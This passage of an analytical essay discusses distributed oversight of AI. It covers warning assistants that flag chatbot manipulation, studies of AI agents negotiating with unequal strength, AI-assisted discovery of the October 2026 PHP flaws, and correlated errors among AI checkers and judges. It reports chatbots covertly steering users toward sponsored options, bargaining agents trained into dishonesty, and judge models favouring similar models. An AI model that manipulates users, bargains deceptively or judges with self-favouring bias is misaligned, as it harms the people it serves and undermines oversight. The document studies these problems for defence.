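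More demanding help did not work better. People who had to write a reply to every warning followed 63.0% of the recommendations, and those who got a briefing beforehand followed about 60%. Neither result differed clearly from the results with no help or with dismissible warnings. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that live warnings protect real people better than a fixed briefing.

Participants could also click a flag on any message that seemed manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. People with dismissible warnings flagged 4.3% of the manipulative messages, hardly more than the 3.7% among people with no help. Clicking a flag may have seemed pointless once a warning had appeared. But when the researchers asked afterwards about awareness of manipulation, it was no higher in this group either. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small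 increase.

Resisting manipulation and recognising it are therefore different achievements, and help with one doesn't always bring the other:

| Study | Help given | Recognised more? | Resisted more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Warning and "Sponsored" labels | Yes | No clear change |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Dismissible warnings during the chat | No clear change | Yes |
| Smith and colleagues | Labels based on the chatbot's own plan | Yes | Yes |

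For the person in the conversation, resisting the persuasion matters more than noticing it, but distributed oversight also needs someone to recognise the problem and report it. A traveller who picks the better hotel without realising that the chatbot was pushing the other one won't report it. The company that runs the chatbot then receives no complaint, and the next customer, who may have no warden, gets the same sales pitch.

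Even people who recognise manipulation may keep it to themselves. Only 4.6% of messages from Smith and colleagues' participants with labels challenged the chatbot's motives, while 40.5% showed no resistance. Participants who objected mostly argued with the advice, and even telling a chatbot that it is biased doesn't alert anyone else.

The warden's records could fill this gap. In the group that could dismiss warnings, AI Watchdog raised an alarm on about 87% of the messages where the script called for manipulation, roughly twenty times the share that users flagged. With the user's permission, a warden could send the messages it flagged to a consumer group. But about a third of AI Watchdog's alarms were on messages where the script called for no manipulation, so someone would have to check the messages before accusing a company.

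It would also be hard to show that the company was responsible, because models sometimes push an option without being instructed to. When an assistant was instructed to hide its goal, Jiang and colleagues' detectors could barely tell instructed pushing from spontaneous pushing, scoring 53 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100. Training the detectors on several styles of instruction raised the score to 84.

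### False alarms when manipulation is rare

Manipulation was common in all of these experiments. It made up half of the conversations with a warden and ten of the chatbot's 28 messages in the AI Watchdog study. Most everyday conversations with a chatbot are presumably honest, which changes what a warning means. Let m be the share of conversations that are manipulative, d the share of those in which the warden gives a warning, and f the share of honest conversations in which it also gives one. Then

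P(manipulative given a warning) = md / [md + (1 − m)f].

Suppose a woman has 1,000 conversations a year, of which ten are manipulative. Her assistant warns her during 90% of the manipulative conversations and 10% of the honest ones. (These numbers are invented.) She gets 9 justified warnings and 99 false ones. Only one warning in twelve is justified, so after a few months she will probably ignore them all.

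She could do much better by using the warden selectively. If all ten manipulative conversations are among the fifty she has with sellers and strangers, she can switch it on only for those fifty. She then gets the same nine justified warnings but only four false ones.

The results from the human study give a rough idea of when a warden is worth having. It prevented 35.0 bad decisions per hundred manipulative conversations and caused 8.6 per hundred honest ones. If every bad decision costs the same, the benefit and the harm are equal when

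35.0m = 8.6(1 − m),

which gives an m of about 20%. Below that, the warden does more harm than good. In the simulations, where it did more damage to honest conversations, the figure is about 40%.

But some bad decisions do more harm than others. If only 1% of conversations are manipulative, a warden is still worthwhile when giving in to manipulation does more than about 24 times as much harm as needless caution. Fraud that could empty someone's savings account easily passes that threshold, but a chatbot recommending a novel does not.

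The wardens in the simulations marked each warning as medium or high risk. High-risk warnings were more than twice as common in manipulative conversations as in honest ones, but medium-risk warnings were more common in honest ones. Showing users only the high-risk warnings should therefore remove many false alarms, though it would also remove some justified warnings.

### Who runs the warden

An assistant that warns its user about persuasion protects her only if it works for her. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguish "platform agents", which serve the company that runs them, from "agent advocates", which serve only the user. A shop that supplied its customers with a warning assistant would have an incentive to make it warn about competitors' chatbots but not the shop's own. Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to become the norm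 because the big platforms already have the users and their data. To help agent advocates compete, they want the public to have access to computing power and capable models that the platforms don't own.

A user who sees only an agent's advice may not be able to detect a conflict of interest. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that nudges someone to stand up. The nudge supports her if her vital signs suggest a health risk, but the same nudge may be exploitative if the agent's main purpose is to satisfy an insurer's rules on behaviour.

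A warden also has to read everything, including conversations about illness, debts and marriages. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of people rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and add that a company with access to many such conversations could work out which users are easiest to steer. They therefore want the warden to run on the user's own device.

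The prototype ran on a server, and a model with 70 billion parameters is too large for most home computers. Gemma 3 4B would fit, and its results against much stronger persuaders suggest that a warden running on a person's own computer can still help. Those results come from simulations, though, and someone still has to install the model and keep it up to date. People with little technical skill might depend on a phone maker or a consumer group to do this, and would then have to trust the instructions that organisation gives the model.

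The warden can also steer its user, since any tool that changes people's decisions this much is persuasive. In one of Wachowiak and colleagues' business-plan conversations, an honest adviser favoured the safer plan, which was the better one. The warden told the user that the adviser was "subtly but persistently steering you away" from the risky plan. This warning was a mistake, but whoever controls a warden could send such messages on purpose. Users might well believe them, as participants rated their trust in the warden at an average of 3.9 out of 5.

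Poonsiriwong and colleagues call their own tool a "second layer of persuasion" and want independent auditors to examine any such monitor. Their participants changed their choices without becoming more aware of manipulation, so they might not have noticed if the tool had been steering them towards a sponsor's hotel. An auditor could run a monitor on the same conversation with different company names and see whether its warnings change. This is easier if the monitor uses an open-weight model and the operator publishes its instructions, because the auditor can then test an exact copy.

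Even an honest warden could become the "protective honeypot" that Smith and colleagues worry about, an interface whose warnings reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulator. Participants in their study had to send at least seven messages, so it couldn't show whether labels would have led people to leave. When a caller claims to be from the bank, the most useful warning may be to hang up and ring the bank's own number, which is good advice even if the warden has misjudged the caller.

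## Deals struck by agents of unequal strength

A warden leaves the decision to its user, but when someone has an agent bargain on her behalf, she hands over the decision too, and she may never read what the other side's agent wrote. If her agent is weaker, she could lose a little in every deal, even if nobody lies to her or pressures her.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude agents trade their belongings for a week. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then listed items, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system, and nobody could step in.

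Anthropic ran four such markets in parallel, with the same people. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants didn't know how the markets differed, and they learned which one was real only after the survey. The real market was all-Opus, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000, so the money Haiku's users lost was hypothetical.

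The p-values below give the chance of a difference at least this large if the two models were really equally good:

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
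| User's satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The median price was $12, so a difference of $2 or $3 is a lot. Some were much larger. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and several buyers bid it up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and came down to $35.

The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, compared with $18.63 when both agents were Opus. Part of this $5.55 difference probably reflects different goods, because the figure in the table, which compares sales of the same item, is only $2.45. Even the same-item figures may be somewhat too high as a measure of haggling, because the agents chose their own trades and Opus may have found better opportunities.

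Missing out on two deals may have hurt Haiku's users more than getting worse prices did. The average person in the real market took part in 5.4 deals, counting each deal once for the buyer and once for the seller, so two deals are more than a third of the average.

### Why the losers didn't notice

People rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. These averages could miss unfairness to Haiku users if the ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, because bad purchases and bad sales would have pulled the average in opposite directions. The satisfaction ratings don't have that problem, and they showed no clear difference either.

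The survey also asked people to rank their results in the four markets. Twenty-eight of them had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 their Haiku result. If the model made no difference to people's preferences, each ranking would be like a coin toss, and the chance of 17 or more heads in 28 tosses is

46,295,513 / 2²⁸ ≈ 17.2%.

A split this uneven in either direction therefore has a 34.5% chance, or about one in three. The sample was also too small to rule out a real preference. Only a split of 20 to 8 or wider would have had a chance below 5%, and even if two thirds of people truly preferred their Opus results, a sample of 28 would have only a 38% chance of including at least 20 of them.

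The more basic reason for not noticing is that a person sees one outcome. The owner of the bike sees $38. Her loss is

(price a better agent would have got) − (price her agent got),

and the first of these numbers appears nowhere in her records. An item that doesn't sell looks like an item nobody wanted. By contrast, one participant noticed a different failure as soon as he came to collect his purchase, because his agent had bought him the exact snowboard he already owned. He had something to compare it with.

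The survey allowed a limited comparison, since people saw their results from all four markets. But the results were bundles of different goods, and people weren't told about the models. Someone pleased to have got a bike may not care that she paid $10 more than necessary.

A stronger model could have helped her only in part. If it had read Haiku's negotiation over the ruby, it might have objected to the opening price of $40. It could not have learned from that conversation that several buyers would push the price to $65, because buyers keep private what they are willing to pay. For a new telephone, any model that can search the web can look up the shop price. For a used bike with a faulty latch, a strong model could simulate the sale many times with different agents, but its estimate would then come from comparing those sales and would be only as good as the simulated buyers. If she had had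 the stronger agent from the start, she would have avoided much of the loss without learning of it.

The experiment was friendlier than a real market. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and one told his agent that "it's important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". The sums were small, and no business was trying to exploit anyone's agent. Larger sums might make people check more carefully, but they would also attract sellers with worse intentions. Only 61 of the 69 participants started the survey, and 52 finished it.

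*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets of 100 agents that included such sellers. In each test, one of five models controlled 20 of the agents. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the deals these sellers agreed to were completed even though the item was missing or in worse condition than stated. When the sellers were told to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4%, and average earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent per week. This suggests how much Project Deal's good-natured setting left out, though the study doesn't compare strong agents with weak ones.

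### Losses on larger purchases

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over real electronic devices, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price and only the seller's agent knew the estimated wholesale cost. The buyer's agent had one of five budgets, from well below cost to 20% above the retail price. To measure the losses, the researchers took 39 negotiations that all the pairings they were comparing had completed. As a baseline they used deals in which the strong model DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, then replaced one side with a weaker model:

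| Weaker model | Buyer paid more by | Seller received less by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1% | 6.9% |

On a $30,000 car, 2% is $600. The sellers lose a larger share of their profit than of the price. If something costs the seller $80 and normally sells for $100, a 14% lower price leaves a profit of $6 instead of $20.

The seller's model generally mattered more than the buyer's. The average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points across seller models when the buyer was GPT-3.5, but by only 2.6 points across buyer models when the seller was GPT-3.5. A person with a weak agent may therefore lose more when selling a car than when buying one. Project Deal found no such difference, with a gap of $2.68 for sellers and $2.45 for buyers.

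Weak agents also made mistakes that a user could easily see. Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, compared with less than 3% for the stronger models. Some agents paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller's agent their budget when asked. A user can catch these mistakes by checking a bank statement or a price tag, but no such document would show the extra 2%.

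All of these models are old now. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet, in three bargaining games and found that some still regularly took more from others. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to do better than its opponents as both buyer and seller, while GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles. GPT-4.1 bargained much better than GPT-4.1 mini, a gap that general benchmarks would not have predicted because they score the two models similarly.

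### When strength enlarges the gains

If an item will be sold anyway and only the price is undecided, one side's gain is the other's loss. But a capable agent may also close a deal that would otherwise have failed, or find terms that suit both sides better. The extra deals Opus made in Project Deal presumably pleased some of the people on the other side.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) measured the two effects separately in 9,840 simulated negotiations over supply contracts. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. When both sides used the same model, the weakest tier achieved 91.0% of the highest possible joint profit and the flagship models achieved 98.9%. The weakest tier also accepted contracts that lost one side money in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for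 the flagships.

A larger total can compensate someone for a smaller share. Suppose two weak agents achieve 91 out of a possible 100 and split it evenly, so each side gets 45.5. If a stronger agent on the other side raised the total to 98.9, the weaker party would be better off as long as it kept more than about 46% of it (45.5/98.9).

That didn't happen when Liang and Xu paired the flagship GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini. The total was about the same as when two copies of one model bargained, and only the split changed. The buyer's share of the profit was:

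| | Buyer: GPT-5-mini | Buyer: GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller: GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| Seller: GPT-5.2 | 35.2% | 37.9% |

Switching to a stronger model would have helped sellers more than buyers. Against a GPT-5.2 opponent, a GPT-5-mini seller would have gained 14.4 points by switching to GPT-5.2, while a GPT-5-mini buyer would have gained only 2.7. This agrees with Zhu, Sun and colleagues' finding that the seller's model matters more, and it suggests that giving every shopper a better agent might change prices less than one would hope.

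The ranking by general ability did not hold across companies. As sellers to the other two companies' flagship models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept 27.3% of the profit, GPT-5.2 kept 43.3% and Gemini 3 Pro kept 47.9%. Two copies of Qwen3-Max achieved 98.7% of the highest possible joint profit, but this fell to 91.9% when Qwen3-Max sold to GPT-5.2 and 94.0% when it sold to Gemini 3 Pro. A business that chose Qwen3-Max as its seller for its general ability would therefore have received a small share of a reduced joint profit.

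The best evidence that one person's agent can help the others comes from *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, so many trades could leave both sides better off. When players could let an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash trade for them, the group's total gains rose, and the gains of players who traded by hand against it rose by 21.6%. The agent proposed better trades than people did and didn't exploit the people it traded with. But everyone in a group had access to the same agent, so the players who traded by hand had chosen to do so. Only 19% of participants liked this arrangement best, while 44% preferred an adviser whose suggestions they could change or ignore. They often did change or ignore them, which made the results worse.

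Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to maximise its own side's earnings, which made it a stronger but less honest bargainer. When they trained the buyer and the seller together, the outcomes favoured the seller and the total gains fell below those of the untrained agents. A firm that can afford such training can therefore gain an advantage without a frontier model, but the two sides may gain less in total.

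### What instructions can do

Users who can't get a better agent can still instruct the one they have, but in Project Deal, telling agents to bargain aggressively didn't help. Items from people who had asked for aggressive selling sold for about $6 more, but those people had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the remaining difference was about $1, which could have been due to chance. People who had asked for aggressive buying paid no less than others.

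Setting the opening price may work better than setting a tone. When Ríos and colleagues had models bargain against copies of themselves, the opening offer strongly predicted the final price, with a rank correlation of 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ruby fits this pattern. So does a surprising result from Miceli-Barone and colleagues, in which agents given the other side's limit did worse than agents without it. Claude Opus 4.7 sellers given the buyer's maximum price kept 28% of the gains, while the buyers, given only a rough range for the seller's limit, took 69%. In about two thirds of the trials, the uninformed agents opened with an offer beyond what the other side could accept, and the informed ones made more modest opening offers and conceded more. A person with a weak agent could choose a bold first price herself, though a human seller might walk away.

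A low spending limit may also help. Zhu, Sun and colleagues found that agents with generous budgets tended to accept the first price within their budget, and got discounts up to nine points smaller than agents with tight budgets did. Some of that difference is automatic, because an agent with a tight budget can complete only cheap deals.

In Liang and Xu's experiments, instructions about how patient an agent should be had the largest effect. With GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini on opposite sides, changing which side was patient moved the buyer's share between about 26% and 67%, while swapping which side had the stronger model moved it by about 17 points. However, each agent knew how patient the other was, which rarely happens in real bargaining.

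The instructions people give their agents can also create inequality. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment by Imas and others in which people wrote the prompts for their own agents. The agents' deals varied more than deals between people did, apparently because the prompts reflected differences between the people who wrote them.

### Making the losses visible

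Software can block some bad deals with simple checks. It can refuse any contract that loses its owner money, any price above the list price and any purchase over budget. Liang and Xu consider an automatic profit check essential for the weakest models. This check would block the fifth of their contracts that lose money, but it would still allow the $38 bike deal.

To catch the bike, someone has to compare prices across many deals. Project Deal's figures show roughly how many. For 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average, with a p-value of 0.011. This implies that the difference for a single item typically strayed from that average by about s = $9.10. An average difference d stands out from the noise when it is more than twice its standard error, s/√n, so the number of matched items has to be at least

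n = (2s/d)² = (2 × 9.10/3.64)² = 25.

The average participant sold fewer than three items in the real market. One person would need years of trading to notice the disadvantage from her own sales, while a marketplace's operator could find it in a week.

Price records work best for standard goods. They can mislead if most sellers of an item use weak agents, since the usual price is then already too low. The records would need to show which model acted for each side, so that people could compare deals involving similar models.

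Disclosing the model would probably help an individual user less. She would have to know how it bargains against the model on the other side, and the results for Qwen3-Max show that she can't infer this from its general reputation. Knowing the model could also bias her judgment. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of 162 people, found that users' ratings of models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance. A user who learns that she had the cheap agent may therefore resent a good deal.

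The clearest answer comes from an audit of matched deals, in which the auditor changes only the user's agent, keeps the item, the instructions and the opposing agent the same, and repeats the negotiation many times. Marketplaces could do this with non-binding trial runs, much as Anthropic did with three of its four markets. The audit should also include rival agents. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) reports that an agent trained only on one-to-one negotiations made far fewer deals once rival agents competed with it for scarce demand. One-to-one tests would have missed this weakness.

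The auditor also needs records of what the agents actually exchanged. In Wang and colleagues' market, the platform marked a deal as completed when both agents confirmed it, even if the seller had never owned the item. The problem showed up only in the separate records of ownership and condition.

Marketplaces hold most of this information, and users see only their own part of it. A company that sells both a cheap agent and an expensive one has a reason to publish comparisons of the two, since these help sell the expensive one. That commercial interest is also a reason to have someone who earns nothing from the upgrade repeat the comparisons.

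## Relying on other people's checks

People don't have to detect every fault themselves if someone else, such as a marketplace operator, finds it and a remedy reaches them in time. This probably works best in software security, because millions of people run the same program and one repair can protect them all.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers fixed two flaws that could let a stranger take control of a web server. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade.

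A developer noticed the first signs of one of these flaws in 2024, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). While fixing a problem from an outside audit, the developer saw that PHP could mishandle a request that ran out of memory. The security team considered several repairs, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking other software. Nobody knew how to exploit the flaw, the team needed a consensus, and work stalled repeatedly. The Foundation, a nonprofit that funds PHP's development, calls the delay "a structural failure".

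Work with frontier models then showed how dangerous the problem was. Krazit (2026) explains in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* that OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme gives open-source projects access to cybersecurity models that the company otherwise restricts. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP under that programme on July 30. On August 11, one of its researchers reported a server takeover attack with the same underlying cause as the 2024 problem. OpenAI independently reported that cause on the same day, and the security firm Wiz reported another route of attack on August 24.

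Developers finished the repair, which touched 390 files, on October 18, according to *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026). They planned to release it on October 22, but word leaked on October 20. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif published a video of its attack by mistake and that copies kept circulating after the firm deleted it. The PHP team moved the release forward by a day. Early on October 21, the security company Chainguard, which had received the repair in advance, published it before the official release. Attackers could then study the repair to work out the flaw while everyone else was still waiting for the release.

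Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. Wikipedia and the Internet Archive were among the major sites affected, according to TechRadar's *PHP security crisis*. By October 22 the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). On October 27, Jones (2026) reported the first successful attack that researchers could confirm, in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*. It was on decoy servers that the AI company Perplexity had set up.

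In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the security industry overreacted. The small number of known successful attacks isn't enough to tell, because many operators had updated or disconnected their sites before attackers had a working method. The flaws were also harder to exploit than officials had expected, which gave everyone more time.

### The delay before a repair arrives

The owner of a small web shop could not have found these flaws herself, but she could install the repair for free and without any AI. For people who installed it, a few auditors' access to strong models made up for having only weak models or none.

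There is less evidence about early access to Claude Mythos. The PHP Foundation worked with Alpha-Omega, a project that funds open-source security, to scan PHP with Mythos earlier in 2026. But the foundation credits the reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with revealing the full danger of the memory problem, so the scan evidently hadn't done so. Website owners outside such a programme benefit from a scan only once its findings lead to an update they can install.

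The weak point in relying on other people's checks is the delay between finding a flaw and repairing it. It took at least 21 months to get from the developer's discovery in 2024 to a repair, and 71 days from Calif's report. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17, four days before the release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), so someone outside the repair effort may already have known about them.

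Installation added a further delay. Six days after the release, operators had updated more than 10 million of the 42 million PHP services on the internet, about a quarter (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*). The security company Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get the repair. Another analysis found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 (15%) of them with versions so old that PHP's developers no longer repair them.

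A stronger model would have helped some of these owners only a little. InfoQ describes operators who spent the first day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked. A free chatbot can answer many of those questions. Moving an old website to a supported version of PHP is harder, and a capable programming agent could save the site's owner a lot of work.

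The warnings also became less accurate as they spread. On the evening of October 20, no technical details were public, so the European Union's cybersecurity service could only advise organisations to prepare for the update or consider disconnecting exposed applications (CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026)). The most repeated advice online was to switch off one setting. Daubois, who had read both official advisories, explains that switching it off helped only with the other flaw, not with the memory problem. None of the write-ups Daubois had read included the stopgap that the advisory listed first for the memory problem. A site owner who saw the same tip in ten places might reasonably have believed that ten experts had confirmed it.

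AI can also lengthen the delay, because it makes reports easy to write. From July to mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The team uses AI to sort reports, but a person makes every decision. On November 19, the developers patched seven more critical flaws, including one that the October repair had only partly fixed (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*), so owners who had updated promptly in October had to update again.

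### Conversations and deals

PHP's repair could protect strangers because every copy of a version had the same flaw, the developers wanted to fix it, and people could install the fix without understanding it. Similarly, when anyone can check a mathematical proof, one valid check is enough for everyone.

A chatbot conversation usually has none of these features. Suppose a shopper in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop realised that the chatbot had talked down a novel she would have loved. She could choose that novel, but the next customer would hear the same kind of sales pitch about other books. Only the company, which profits from the chatbot's instructions, could change them.

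Discoveries about deals are even harder to pass on. If someone whose agent sold her bike for $38 in Project Deal learned that a stronger agent could have got $65, she would know something about her agent. But a neighbour who had sold a guitar to a different buyer would still not know what the guitar was worth or how much his own agent had lost him.

Some private dealings use the same text for many people. If a landlord uses one lease for 400 flats and a tenant discovers that its deposit clause is unlawful, a tenants' association can tell the other 399. A bank can likewise warn customers about a fraudulent email that went to thousands of them. But AI makes it easy to write a different lease for each tenant and a different email for each victim, so a warning about particular wording may soon be useless. A warning about the method, such as advice to ring the bank's own number, stays useful for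 longer.

### When two checkers make the same mistake

Even when a discovery can spread, someone has to make it first. If twenty people each have a 10% chance of catching a fraud, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will catch it. This assumes that their chances are independent, which may not be true if they all ask similar AI assistants.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study the simplest case, in which two checkers judge the same claims. False agreement happens when both accept the same false claim, so that neither raises an alarm. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that the two checkers accept, which is one minus each checker's error detection rate. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent. Then the share of false claims that both accept is

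FA = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap in errors that independent checkers would have by chance. The second is the covariance, the extra overlap from a tendency to fail on the same claims. The covariance equals the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. A yes-or-no error with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept a false claim 0.5% of the time. If the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.3, it adds 0.3 × 0.300 × 0.218, or about 2 percentage points, which raises the rate to about 2.5%. The rate can't exceed 5%, because the second checker accepts only 5% of false claims.

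The less accurate checker helps a user by exposing the better checker's mistakes. In this example, it exposes 90% of them if the two checkers' errors are independent, about half if r is 0.3, and none if the errors overlap as much as possible. The value of a second opinion can therefore change with the overlap even when each checker's accuracy stays the same.

The formula is exact and doesn't assume independence, but the error rates and the correlation must all be measured on the same set of claims known to be false. A correlation measured on exam questions may not hold for leases. The formula also covers only two checkers that each accept or reject a claim, and it leaves out the true claims that they wrongly reject.

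People with weak checkers mainly need more accurate ones, while people with strong checkers have more to gain from adding checkers that make different mistakes. Zhou and colleagues found a checker that accepted 83% of a stronger model's wrong answers. Two such checkers would both accept 69% of the wrong answers if their errors were independent, and 73% if their errors had a correlation of 0.3. Independence helps little here because each checker is wrong so often. If two checkers each accepted only 5% of wrong answers, both would accept 0.25% if their errors were independent, but about 1.7% with the same correlation of 0.3.

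### How many votes a crowd is worth

A similar calculation shows what happens when many people ask similar assistants and then vote. If n votes all have the same error rate and each pair has the same correlation r, their average is only as steady as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent votes. This follows from the variance of an average. The average of n independent votes has a variance of v/n, where v is the variance of a single vote, and correlation multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)r.

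| Number of people | Independent votes if r = 0.1 | Independent votes if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1 million | 10.0 | 3.3 |

As the crowd grows, the effective number of independent votes approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between votes, so at r = 0.3 it never exceeds about 3.3. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study by Kohli in which nine frontier models acting as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. By the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

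This limit applies to votes and averages. Distributed oversight sometimes needs only one person to notice, and then adding people remains useful for longer. In the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated chances, some frauds are easy for everyone to spot and others are hard for everyone. With the same average chance of 10%, the probability that at least one of twenty people spots the fraud is 88% if they are independent, but about 45% if the correlation is 0.3. With a thousand people at that correlation, it is about 77%, still less than for twenty independent people. The exact figures depend on the model, but a large crowd clearly has some value as long as the one person who notices can persuade the rest.

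### Asking a model from another company

Checking an answer with another company's chatbot should catch some errors that the original chatbot would miss, but the best available measurements suggest the gain may be small.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families on five sets of true and false claims. For the comparison between families, they did not use the models' written answers. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from a model's internal activity whether a claim was true. They used two kinds of probe:

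| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Choosing a checker from another family made the errors less alike, but it reduced false agreement by less than one percentage point with one probe and slightly increased it with the other. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair matters a great deal. Company is a poor guide to that choice, and accuracy is a better one. Probes had less false agreement than the models' own yes-or-no verdicts, almost entirely because they made fewer errors rather than different ones.

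The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that had it, so these verdicts were quick. Current chatbots that reason at length or search the web may differ from one another more, particularly if they find different sources, but this needs testing.

Users can also catch some shared errors without knowing the right answer by asking about a claim and its opposite in separate conversations. If two assistants both accept that a clause is enforceable and also that it isn't, both have made a mistake. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the models' false agreements, depending on the data. The rest were consistent errors, in which both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same to a user as agreement on the truth.

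Progress may be making the problem worse. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that the mistakes of more capable models resemble one another more. Simply counting agreements would be misleading here, because accurate models agree often just by being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The measure that Goel and colleagues started from removes this effect:

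similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models match on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for how confident the models are and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

They also found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% for Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. All nine judges showed this preference, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the models being judged. Someone who uses one model to check a similar model's answer may therefore get an approval that depends more on the similarity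 than on whether the answer is correct.

All of these models are old, and exam questions are not much like a fraudulent email. But if the trend has continued, giving everybody the same few strong models would reduce each person's errors and make the remaining ones more widely shared. In an invented example, two weak checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, so 5.6% of false claims get past both. Two stronger checkers each accept 10%, with a correlation of 0.4, so 4.6% get past both. The stronger pair is better, but it would be worse if its errors' correlation rose above about 0.5.

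The PHP audits may show a hint of this similarity. Calif, working in OpenAI's programme, and OpenAI itself reported the same cause on the same day. They may both have found it using similar models. But the problem was also real and serious, and a person had noticed it two years before.

### What people know at first hand

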